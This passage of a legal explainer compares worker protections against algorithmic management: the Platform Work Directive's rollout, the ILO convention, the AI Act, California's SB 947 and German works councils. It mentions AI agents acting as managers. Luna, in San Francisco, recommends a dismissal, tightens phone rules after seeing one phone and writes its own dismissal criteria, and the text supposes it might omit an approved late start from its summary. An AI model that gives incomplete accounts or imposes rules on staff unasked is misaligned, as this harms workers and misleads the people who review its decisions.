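Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can bring proceedings on workers' behalf, subject to national rules. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as those articles concern personal data and can impose fines up to the ceiling that applied in the €825 million Uber case.

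### The countries that met the deadline

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia implemented the Directive by 2 December 2026, according to a survey by EUobserver. About ten more countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the Directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) presents the survey along with a warning from unions that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) summarises the same survey.

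Lithuania's parliament passed the changes on 1 December, just before the directive's deadline, by 93 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, a parliamentary press release. 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that they apply from January, so couriers still had to wait a few weeks after the vote.

Estonia and Lithuania describe their approach to automated decisions rather differently. Estonia's minister of economy and industry, Erkki Keldo, complained that platforms could cut someone's pay or access to work without giving that person a good way to ask for an explanation or contest the decision. But he also promised to implement the Directive in its minimum form, to protect the freedom to do business (Tähismaa, 2026, in *Valitsus*). If the final law took that minimum form, an Estonian courier would wait up to two weeks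 for a reply while suspended, like the courier in the example.

The Lithuanian press release emphasises human oversight by the platform and more information for workers. It doesn't mention a worker's right to have an individual decision reviewed, although the Directive requires that right. Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, said the package went slightly beyond the minimum, but the release identifies no extra protection for someone contesting a suspension. Judging by the public descriptions, Estonia puts more weight on a worker's power to challenge a decision, and Lithuania on the platform's duty to supervise its software. Neither country's officials publicised suspensive effect, which would have been the most valuable addition.

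Bolt and Wolt expected the Estonian bill to bring no serious changes to how they work, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). They may already do most of what it requires, expect its demands to be easy to meet, or want to sound calm about a law they cannot stop.

### What the Directive leaves to each country

National lawmakers decide whether to add suspensive effect. They also set penalties outside data protection, choose the bodies that settle disputes, and determine whether self-employed couriers can have representatives and whether people should control decisions beyond suspensions and dismissals. *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* (Savickas, 2026) reports that Lithuania's government was divided in June over whether a person or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. The Directive requires platforms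 to disclose the main factors in a price but lets software set it.

Subcontracting could weaken the rights further. Some couriers work for a small firm that supplies labour to the platform, so the company whose software suspends them is not their employer. Article 3 requires countries to give these couriers the same level of protection, but largely lets each country decide how. The Bundesrat, which represents the states in Germany's parliament, suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that banning subcontracted labour would help. A suspended courier would at least not be sent back and forth between two companies.

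### Where no law has passed

Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and France's labour minister had said France would be late. A courier in Berlin who is wrongly suspended in the same way therefore can't simply invoke Article 11 against her platform.

A directive binds governments, and the EU Court of Justice has long held that it cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In Faccini Dori (1994), a woman tried to cancel a correspondence course. Italy had not yet implemented the directive that gave consumers a right to cancel, and the Court ruled that she could not rely on it against the seller. A courier whose country has not implemented the Platform Work Directive likewise cannot rely on it against a private platform.

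The Directive can still help her indirectly. Now that the deadline for implementing it has passed, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A judge might read a general duty to treat a contractual partner fairly as including a duty to give reasons. But a judge can't contradict a clear national rule or invent a two-week deadline that no statute contains.

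She could also sue the state. In Francovich (1991), the Court ruled that a government may have to compensate people who lose money because it did not implement a directive. The claimants were Italian workers whose insolvent employers had left their wages unpaid. But the courier would have to show that the missing law caused her loss, and the lack of suspensive effect makes this difficult. The government could argue that she might have waited two weeks and lost the same €960 even if it had implemented the Directive.

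For now, she can rely most on the rights she already had. The GDPR applies in full, including Article 22 if no person was genuinely involved in the suspension, and national employment law protects her if she is an employee. The Commission has urged governments to implement the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026), and it can take late countries to court. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Such fines may make a government act sooner, but they don't compensate the people who went without the rights.

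### The International Labour Organization's convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. It covers digital labour platforms in any country that ratifies it, whether their workers are employees or self-employed. Countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where serious difficulties arise, but must give their reasons.

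Articles 13 to 15 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) cover automated systems. Before engaging people, a platform must tell them that it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to generate decisions about it, and how far this affects their working conditions. Governments must ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly and in keeping with fundamental rights at work. People can ask for a written explanation when a system generates a decision that significantly harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can also ask for a review if the platform withholds their pay, suspends or closes their account, or ends their engagement.

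The Convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews. This is much looser than the Directive, which requires a person to make the decision to suspend. The Convention sets no deadline beyond avoiding "unreasonable delay", and grants a review only "as appropriate". It also covers only decisions *generated* by a system, while the Directive includes those that a system supported. A platform could therefore try to avoid the Convention's rules by having an employee approve each suspension, and then argue much as Uber did in Amsterdam. Neither the Convention nor the Directive puts a decision on hold when a worker requests a review.

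*Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), an early legal analysis, describes the treaty as a product of significant compromises, which is unsurprising for a text meant to suit countries with very different labour laws. Even a loosely worded right to an explanation would be a considerable gain for a driver in a country that has none.

The Convention offers self-employed workers more than the Directive does in one respect. Article 5 gives all platform workers the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health, without suffering "undue consequences". Susan, the Nairobi driver who felt unable to refuse unsafe trips, could use such a right if Kenya ratified the Convention. She would need to show that the danger was imminent and serious, which might exclude a pickup that merely felt wrong.

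The Convention enters into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so it could not bind anyone before June 2027. It binds only the countries that ratify it, and they must then write its rules into their own laws or collective agreements, or apply them through their courts. It also covers only platform work. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the risks that justified urgent rules for platforms also exist outside them.

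## What rights do employees outside platform work have?

Suppose one AI system sets the shifts of a warehouse employee in the EU, and another compares her picking speed with a target and sends her warnings. She gets a warning for slow picking because the system recorded her low count but not the 40 minutes when her scanner wasn't working. If she delivered parcels through an app in a country that had implemented the Platform Work Directive, she could demand an explanation and a review within two weeks. As a warehouse employee, she would rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, mostly from December 2027, the EU's AI Act.

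The GDPR does little to limit the targets a system sets for employees. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure. They cite an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU companies, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

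### What the AI Act offers her

The AI Act puts the heaviest obligations on "high-risk" uses of AI. In employment, these include systems that select job applicants, inform decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. The system that measures the picker's speed fits this description. The scheduling system would fit it if it gave faster pickers better shifts, but perhaps not if it only matched people's availability to the warehouse's needs.

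Most of these obligations fall on the company that develops the system. *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape's briefing for members of the European Parliament, summarises the employer's obligations as informing workers before using the system and ensuring human oversight. The people who oversee the system need competence, training and authority, and the employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months. But the notice only has to tell the picker that a high-risk AI system will be used on her. Her employer can leave out the data, the target and what happens to people who miss it.

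An employer can also take on the developer's obligations. A company that puts a general-purpose AI agent in charge of staff may turn the agent into a high-risk system and count as its provider under the Act. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, fits the Act's employment category well because it hires baristas, gives them tasks and checks their sales.

The right to an explanation is probably the most useful provision for the picker. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), which reproduces the text, the right applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the worker considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

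Article 86 fills the gap the Amsterdam court left in the GDPR, because it also covers decisions a manager makes after reading a recommendation.

An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act would not by itself get the picker's warning withdrawn. A dismissal is clearly significant enough for Article 86 to apply, but a first warning may not be, although she could argue that it brings dismissal closer. The article sets no deadline for the explanation. If the explanation shows that nobody knew about the broken scanner, the Act does not oblige her employer to do anything about it. She can complain to the public authority that supervises AI systems, but that authority enforces the Act and has no general power to cancel a warning.

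### When these rights begin

The AI Act's employment rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force six days before that deadline. It moved the obligations for high-risk employment systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The official reason, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was that the technical standards and the bodies that would check compliance were not ready. Until the obligations apply, the Act does not require the picker's employer to tell her about the system or appoint anyone to oversee it.

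It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a different chapter from the postponed obligations and is not on the guide's list of 11 changes, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right only concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines them has been postponed. The picker could argue that the Act's list already describes her employer's system, while her employer could answer that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. No court has yet chosen between these readings, so she would be unwise to rely on hers.

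Some systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas describes a grace period for types of system that were lawfully on the market before the new date, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A warehouse that bought its monitoring software in 2026 could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without the new obligations. An AI agent would probably lose this exemption sooner, because its developer updates it often. Replacing the underlying model, as Andon Labs did with Mona, looks like a significant change, though the Act does not mention that case.

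Two provisions already apply. Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers must also take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems, such as supervisors who approve warnings. Until July 2026 they had to ensure that these staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the duty no longer requires a particular result.

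### What a platform worker has that she lacks

The table compares the AI Act with the Platform Work Directive. Both workers also have the GDPR.

| | Platform worker, once her country has implemented the Directive | Other employee, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Automated monitoring and decision-making systems, with or without AI | High-risk AI systems only |
| Notice | Which systems, what data, the main factors and their relative importance | That the employer will use a high-risk AI system on her |
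| Dismissal or suspension | A person must take the decision | The employer must have people oversee the system |
| Explanation | Of any decision that a system took or supported; written reasons for serious ones without asking | On request, for significant decisions that she considers harmful |
| Review | A written reply within two weeks | None |
| Correction | Within two weeks, or compensation, if the decision infringed her rights | None |

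The Act's limit to AI matters because many of these tools don't use AI. If the picker's employer replaced its AI system with a fixed rule that warned anyone who picked fewer than 100 items an hour, the Act would no longer apply, but she would still get the same warning. A fixed rule is easier to understand and check, which is a fair reason to regulate it more lightly, but it would just as easily fail to account for her broken scanner.

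### What the European Parliament asked for

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. Pape describes the requested law as a directive, but Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) reports that Parliament's text did not specify the type of law.

Under the request, employers would have to tell workers how these systems affect their working conditions and what data the systems collect, so the picker could find out that the software measured only her speed. Employers would also have to consult workers' representatives. A representative who knew the warehouse could then ask what the system did when a scanner broke, before any worker received a warning. The problem is easiest to fix at that stage, but this safeguard only works where workers have representatives.

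Parliament wanted to ban employers from processing information about workers' emotional states, private communications or location outside working hours. This ban would matter less to the picker, whose problem is that the employer recorded too little.

Parliament's provisions on human involvement would help her most. Parliament wanted to leave disciplinary decisions, including warnings, to people, so software could no longer issue a warning alone. She would also have the right to ask for a review, in which she could mention the scanner.

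The request also covers workers' autonomy, mental health and work–life balance. An employer might have to lower a target that nobody could meet without skipping breaks, even if the system applied it accurately to everyone. A review of one picker's warning would not lead to this change, because the reviewer would check the picker's count against the target and find the warning correct.

The Commission replied on 10 March 2026. It repeated its commitment to answer Parliament with a legislative act once it had consulted employers and unions, but stressed the enforcement of existing protections and spoke of "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. Agence Europe quotes a parliamentary source who called the reply "real doublespeak". That seems harsh for a letter written during a legally required consultation, although the Commission avoided committing to any of the specific provisions.

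### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission plans to address algorithmic management in a broader proposal, the Quality Jobs Act, which may also cover health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement. The first consultation, in December 2025 and January 2026, received replies from 12 trade union bodies and 22 employers' organisations, according to the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The second ran from July to 28 September. The stated aims for algorithmic management were to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

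Those aims leave open whether the picker would get a right to a review. In August, Angene (2026) noted in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws. At the end of November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped for adoption in early December. By 5 December 2026, the Commission had not published a proposal.

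The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. If a proposal covering employees in warehouses and shops moved at the same pace, those employees would wait until the end of 2031 for national laws, and longer in countries that missed the deadline.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the new law to guarantee independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. Independent review would improve on the Platform Work Directive, whose text lets the employee who made a decision also review it. Aloisi and De Stefano also call for a duty to suspend harmful systems. Suspensive effect, by contrast, would put one contested warning on hold while the system kept running. A faulty speed monitor may need to be switched off for everyone, but an employee with an unusual grievance against a system that mostly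 works needs the decision about her paused.

### The employers' case against a new law

BDA, Germany's central employers' association, speaks for a million companies that employ 30.5 million people. In its May 2026 position paper, *Only competitive companies can create quality jobs*, BDA argues that many EU and national rules already cover AI and algorithmic management at work. It wants the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act, the GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and health and safety law before adding new rules. In its view, duplicate rules are already holding back the use of digital technology, and agreements between employers and unions suit different industries better than rigid legislation.

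The claim that existing law is enough is most convincing for an employee in a German firm with a works council, which has strong rights over monitoring technology. It is much less convincing for the picker, because no EU rule requires her employer to reconsider a warning that a supervisor approved, and the AI Act would not cover a fixed-rule system. The Platform Work Directive, which BDA includes among the overlapping laws, does not protect her either.

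BDA's point about paperwork is stronger. An employer that introduces AI monitoring may have to assess its effects on personal data and on health and safety, and will later also have to comply with the AI Act. Combining the assessments could save time without taking any rights from workers. But giving a right to review to workers who don't yet have one would not duplicate anything.

The paper does not estimate how much new rights would slow adoption. The share of companies with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and then to about one in five, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, quoted by the European Trade Union Confederation. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act during that period, so the prospect of regulation evidently did not stop growth. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the employment rules, because employers have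 not had to comply with them.

In the OECD survey, algorithmic management is only somewhat less common among European firms than among American ones. But Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that 67% of the American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% of the European ones. Stan attributes this gap to the law, though unions, management habits or a reluctance among European managers to admit to the practice could also explain some of it. If the law is responsible for even half of the gap, European rules have discouraged firms from sanctioning workers with software far more than from using algorithmic management at all.

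Involving workers also does not necessarily cancel the benefits to the company. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. The sample is small and German companies are used to consultation, but the experiment is more direct evidence on the question than BDA provides.

BDA also wants to rule out stricter national versions of EU rules. The Commission noted in its March reply that countries may currently adopt rules on AI and workers' data that favour workers more than the AI Act and the GDPR do. Uniform rules would be simpler for a company operating in ten countries. They would also prevent a government from giving the picker a right to review before the EU agreed on one.

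### The unions' case for one

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants binding legislation. Its reply to the Commission's first consultation cites an EU survey in which 84% of workers wanted more protection of their privacy and 77% wanted their representatives involved in the design and use of workplace technology. Two thirds also believed that AI and algorithmic management helped them work faster and better, so most of them do not want the technology removed.

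Pape summarises the ETUC's demand as regulation based on the principle of "human in control". That principle could fix the picker's warning only if it included a right to challenge the decision and have it overturned. A supervisor who controlled the system but hadn't heard about the scanner would probably have approved the warning too. The lack of such a right is the biggest gap in current EU law for employees, and the unions' case is strongest on this point.

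It is weaker on whether another right would change much in practice. In the same survey, only 12% of workers said their employer had given them access to their personal data, and 6% had seen the results of the automated analysis. Yet the GDPR has entitled them to a copy of their data since 2018. Some will never have asked, and others may not have known they could. The ETUC itself complains of a gap between formal rights and reality, which it blames partly on labour inspectorates' lack of capacity. BDA also wants countries to fix shortcomings in their inspectorates, one of the few points on which the two organisations agree.

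Better inspection would help the picker get her data but not a review, because she has no right to a review that an inspector could enforce. She needs both that right and a means of enforcing it, and enforcing existing law, as BDA prefers, would provide only the means.

The unions would also have to settle which decisions workers could challenge. A warehouse with 500 employees who each work five shifts a week makes 2,500 shift allocations in that time. Formally reviewing each one on request could overwhelm the managers, and the picker might wait longer for an answer about her warning. Limiting full review to discipline, dismissal and substantial losses of pay or hours would avoid that, but a series of slightly bad shifts might then never qualify, even if together they harmed her more than the warning did.

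### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California has gone further than the EU in one respect by passing, on its second attempt, a law specifically about employers who use software to help discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Its supporters called it the No Robo Bosses Act. HR Dive reports that Newsom shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools, and to overly broad restrictions. The veto stood in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025).

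Its successor, SB 947, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) explains that the bill dropped advance notice and required employers to give notice only after using a system for discipline or dismissal. As introduced, the bill also banned tools meant to predict employees' behaviour. The final law narrowed this ban to predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them for it.

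Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. This standard, which a 30-second approval would probably not meet, is clearer than the EU's requirement that a human "take" the decision.

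The employer must then give the employee a separate written notice in plain language when it tells her about the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output. It must also give the contact details of a person she can ask for more information. She can also request a meaningful description of her data that the system used.

However, the picker's warning might still stand after all of this. The reviewer could compare it with the same productivity data, find the same low count and conclude that the system was right. The law allows the reviewer to interview witnesses but does not require anyone to ask the employee what happened. It also gives her no right to a second review once she has received the notice. She can ring the contact person and explain about the scanner, but this law does not require that person to reconsider.

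The dismissal by the AI agent Luna happened in San Francisco a year before SB 947 takes effect. Under the law, the employee would probably still have lost the job, because the attendance record supported Luna's recommendation. But Andon Labs would have had to state in writing that it relied primarily on an AI system, unless it could show that it hadn't. It might well have been able to show that, because its own staff took part in the dismissal. The law does not define "primarily", so employers will probably argue over the word much as Uber argued over "solely" in Amsterdam.

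Legislators narrowed the bill considerably before it became law. An earlier version covered independent contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis, whereas the final law protects employees. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages under the law. They had planned to give an employee a copy of her data covering 12 months, but she now gets only a description of it. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

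The basic penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at the state's minimum wage. A large retailer could treat that as a minor cost, although courts can also order other remedies, including punitive damages. The burden of proof should worry employers more. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The obvious way to prove either is to keep a record of each review.

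The Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo" during an investigation. Using this power to keep an employee in her job would work much like suspensive effect, which the Platform Work Directive lacks. But the employee would have to persuade an official to act, probably after her dismissal had already taken effect.

The law does not apply to employees under a collective agreement that explicitly waives it, sets their pay and conditions, and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this exemption to negotiate a proper appeal, but a weak one might give up the law's protection in exchange for something else.

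### Privacy rules, Colorado and the United Kingdom

SB 947 leaves California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions in place. The state approved these rules in September 2025, and businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to companies large enough to fall under the state's consumer privacy law and cover decisions about hiring, work allocation, pay, discipline and dismissal. Companies must give notice before using a system and explain on request how they used it to reach a decision.

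People can also opt out, with some exceptions, such as when the company offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision. That appeal is more useful to a dismissed employee than anything in SB 947, because she can present her own evidence to someone able to act on it. But these rules apply only where technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. If a manager properly considers the technology's recommendation before deciding, the employee has only the weaker rights in SB 947.

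The California State Senate called SB 947 the first law of its kind in the nation when announcing it. Colorado had already passed a broader AI act in 2024, which let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse employment decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Those rights would have suited the picker's case well, but in 2025 the legislature postponed the act before any employer had to comply with it.

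Britain, by contrast, loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An employer that leaves a significant decision entirely to software must still tell the employee about it and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British picker facing dismissal over her speed could therefore tell a person about the scanner, but the dismissal could take effect while she waited for a response.

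The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". This puts into statute roughly the test that EU regulators and the Amsterdam court developed. A British employee therefore loses these safeguards once a manager has been meaningfully involved, even if the manager made the same mistake as the software. She would then have to rely on her employer's appeal procedure or the law of unfair dismissal.

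## What can a works council do that an individual appeal cannot?

A works council can change the rule behind a decision, which an individual appeal leaves in place. If the warehouse picker with the broken scanner appealed and won, the employer would withdraw her warning, but the software would still treat the next broken scanner as slow work. Before the system issued any warnings, a works council could demand that the employer not count the minutes when a scanner is offline.

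A works council's power to insist on its position depends on the country. In Germany, its powers come from the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English. Staff elect the council every four years. On some matters, the employer cannot act until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides.

### What needs the council's consent

The most important provision for AI managers is section 87(1) no. 6, which requires the works council's consent for introducing and using "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" as "suitable", according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), so the employer's intention doesn't matter. A scheduling agent that records who swaps shifts would qualify even if the employer bought it only to write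 rotas.

Employers largely accept this. Südwesttextil, an association of textile companies, writes in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that AI systems regularly need the council's agreement because the theoretical possibility of monitoring is enough to require it. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the provision also covers software without AI. A program that warned anyone who picked fewer than 100 items an hour would need the council's consent because it measures performance.

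Noerr describes the power as a right of defence, which means the council has a say once the employer decides to introduce a device. The right covers monitoring rather than targets. The council probably could not veto a target of 100 items an hour, but it could refuse a system that used item counts to issue warnings.

Other parts of section 87 cover the distribution of working hours, leave schedules, bonus rates and rules of conduct, which make up much of an AI manager's work. But the section has gaps. Luna, the San Francisco shop's agent, tightened the rules on phone use after seeing one employee with a phone. A German employer could probably have done the same without the works council's consent, because the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2023 that a ban on private phone use during working hours concerns how people do their work, which section 87 leaves to the employer. The employer would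 still have needed consent for the camera.

Under section 90, the employer must also tell the council about plans to use AI in working procedures, and consult it early enough for its objections to affect the plans. Section 80(3) lets the council call in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but the Act treats the need as given when the council has to assess AI. The council must still agree the details with the employer, so the two sides may disagree about the choice of expert and the fee.

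Section 95 requires the works council's consent for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines drafted with AI. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) gives the example of a tool that filters employees for redundancy, which may trigger this right. A general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot typically would not trigger it. If an agent wrote its own criteria for choosing whom to dismiss, as Luna did in its handbook, a German employer would struggle to argue that section 95 did not apply.

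### When the two sides cannot agree

Either side can take a deadlock under section 87 to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members, and they agree on an independent chair or let the labour court appoint one. The chair does not vote at first. If the members tie, the committee discusses the matter further and votes again, this time with the chair, whose vote can break the tie. The employer pays for the procedure.

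The committee can approve a system that the council opposes, so co-determination is not an absolute veto. In one such case, a committee set the terms for a new personnel management system, including when the employer could use log data to monitor staff. The council challenged the decision, partly over the processing of employees' data in the United States. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* explains that the regional labour court in Hesse upheld the committee's decision and held that the council could not enforce co-determination over data protection. The employer still had to comply with the GDPR, but the council couldn't delay the software to negotiate how the employer would comply.

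The council's main advantage is that it can delay the use of a system. According to KPMG Law's *Erfolgreiches Change Management in der HR-Abteilung* (2025), an employer may not introduce or use such software without involving the council, and if it does so anyway, the council can seek an interim injunction against its use. For a whole system, this works much like suspensive effect. The courier who contests her suspension stays locked out while the platform reviews her case, whereas here the employer has to wait.

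An injunction's usefulness depends on its wording. According to Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026), the Federal Labour Court has held that when a council enforces an injunction, the court must interpret the order itself to determine exactly what the employer may not do. A council with an order against a named product could therefore expect a dispute if the employer installed a similar product under another name.

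Employers object mainly to the delay. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) reports that negotiations over IT systems typically take months, and the law firm Luther complains that some councils obstruct software just to exercise their rights. Both firms advise employers, but the complaint is plausible, because a council that can hold up a system the company badly needs will sometimes use that power to win unrelated concessions.

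Some of the delay is avoidable. The Act allows a standing conciliation committee, and KPMG Law recommends setting one up early if agreement looks unlikely. The Bavarian business association vbw offers members a template, *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), which sets the general rules once and leaves the details of each AI system to a separate agreement. Ruhr-Universität Bochum has also published an annotated model agreement, and argues that early cooperation has practical advantages even where relations have been poor. Months of negotiation are easier to justify for software that will rate every employee for years than for a program that transcribes meetings.

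### Why the council lost in Hamburg

The first German ruling on a works council and generative AI went against the council. A global medical technology manufacturer let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools and published guidelines on its intranet. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, to use ChatGPT employees had to open a private account at their own expense and access it through a web browser. The group works council asked the employer to block ChatGPT, and the employer refused.

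The council then applied for a temporary injunction to prohibit staff from using the tools and remove the information from the intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The Hamburg Labour Court rejected the application on 16 January 2024. It found no right of co-determination over rules of conduct, monitoring devices or health protection, the three parts of section 87 that the council had relied on (Employment Law Worldview).

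The decisive facts were that use was voluntary, the accounts were private, and the employer could not see what anyone typed. Keßenich therefore limits the result to voluntary use through private accounts in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI Systems*. An employer can hardly monitor employees through a system it cannot look into, so the decision seems right on its facts.

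The ruling would not help an employer that installed an AI manager, because such a system has to collect data on staff to direct them, and the employer controls that data. Even company accounts for the same chatbot could change the outcome if they let the employer see who used it and when. But the ruling leaves a gap for informal use. A supervisor who privately asked a chatbot which of her staff deserved a warning would be using AI to manage people, and the council might never find out.

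### A hearing before every dismissal

Section 102 also gives the council a role in individual cases. The employer must tell the council the reasons for every planned dismissal and hear its view, and a dismissal that skips this step is void. In California, by comparison, an employer that breaks the new law on automated dismissals faces a basic penalty of $500. German law also requires dismissals to be made by signed letter on paper, so an agent connected to the payroll system could stop someone's wages but could not validly dismiss them.

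The council has a week to respond to an ordinary dismissal, and the Act treats it as having agreed if it misses that deadline. It has three days if the employer wants to dismiss someone without notice. The council should speak to the employee where this seems necessary. In the earlier example, a manager approved a shop assistant's dismissal for lateness after 30 seconds. The AI agent might have left an approved late start out of its summary, but a works councillor who asked the shop assistant what had happened would probably hear about it.

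If the works council formally objects to an ordinary dismissal, the employer can still go ahead with it. But if the employee sues, they can demand to stay in the job from the end of the notice period until the court's final decision. Neither the Platform Work Directive nor the ILO's convention provides this suspensive effect.

The council can object only on five grounds, which include an unfair choice of whom to make redundant, a breach of agreed selection guidelines, and the possibility of another job in the company. A mistake in the software's data is not one of them. For the late shop assistant, the council might do better to argue that he could keep working on a later shift if he agreed to change his contract. The employer can also ask the court to release it from the duty to keep the employee if the lawsuit has little chance of success, the objection is plainly unfounded, or keeping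 him would be an unreasonable financial burden.

Section 102 does not cover warnings, so the picker would have to use weaker rights. She can state her case to the people responsible, bring a works councillor to look at her personnel file, and have her own comment about the scanner added to it. The council can also take up her complaint. It can take some complaints to the conciliation committee, but not those about a legal entitlement. German courts let employees sue to have an unjustified warning removed, so her complaint is probably about a legal entitlement, and she would have to go to court.

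### What Deutsche Telekom agreed

Deutsche Telekom, which has over 79,000 employees in Germany, negotiated one of the better documented agreements on AI in personnel management. The agreement covers Eightfold, a system that compares people's qualifications with the requirements of jobs and projects and recommends the closest matches. According to Bargmann's *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (2025), the company had about 4,000 vacancies in 2024. Recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and about 40 more to choose someone, by which time applicants might have gone elsewhere.

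The group works council and the company negotiated for 20 days from the summer of 2023 and signed a pilot agreement in early 2024. They already had a joint charter under which AI may not analyse emotions and may only make suggestions on personnel matters, so an automatic warning would break it.

| Subject | What the Eightfold agreement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The software recommends and people decide | Busy recruiters may accept recommendations unchecked |
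| Criteria | Matching uses only job title, experience, education and skills | People with unusual careers may never reach the shortlist |
| Barred data | The system may store age, sex or disability but may not use them for matching or predictions | Recruiters must apply any preference for disabled or internal applicants themselves |
| Purpose | The company may use staff data only for agreed purposes, and only anonymised data to train the AI | The ban on monitoring individuals exempts analysis of their skills and forecasts based on it |
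| Checks | Joint reviews, user surveys and yearly outside audits for bias | The council receives a summary of the audit |
| End of the pilot | Permanent use requires an evaluation and new negotiations | Removing such a large system may be unrealistic by then |

The closed list of criteria is probably the most valuable clause. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the council's IT committee, accepts that the algorithm is a black box that keeps changing, but the council can check which data may go into it without understanding its calculations. The company can also improve the matching without asking again, as long as it keeps to the four criteria.

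The promise that people decide is less secure. Suriano told Bargmann that recruiters were working with the old and new systems at once while the company still expected the same efficiency, so they might adopt suggestions without checking them. The exemption for forecasts also matters. Managers can see each team member's estimated risk of leaving and how much the loss would hurt, although the agreement states that the system is not intended to monitor individuals. An employee might be passed over for training because of that estimate without ever knowing it existed.

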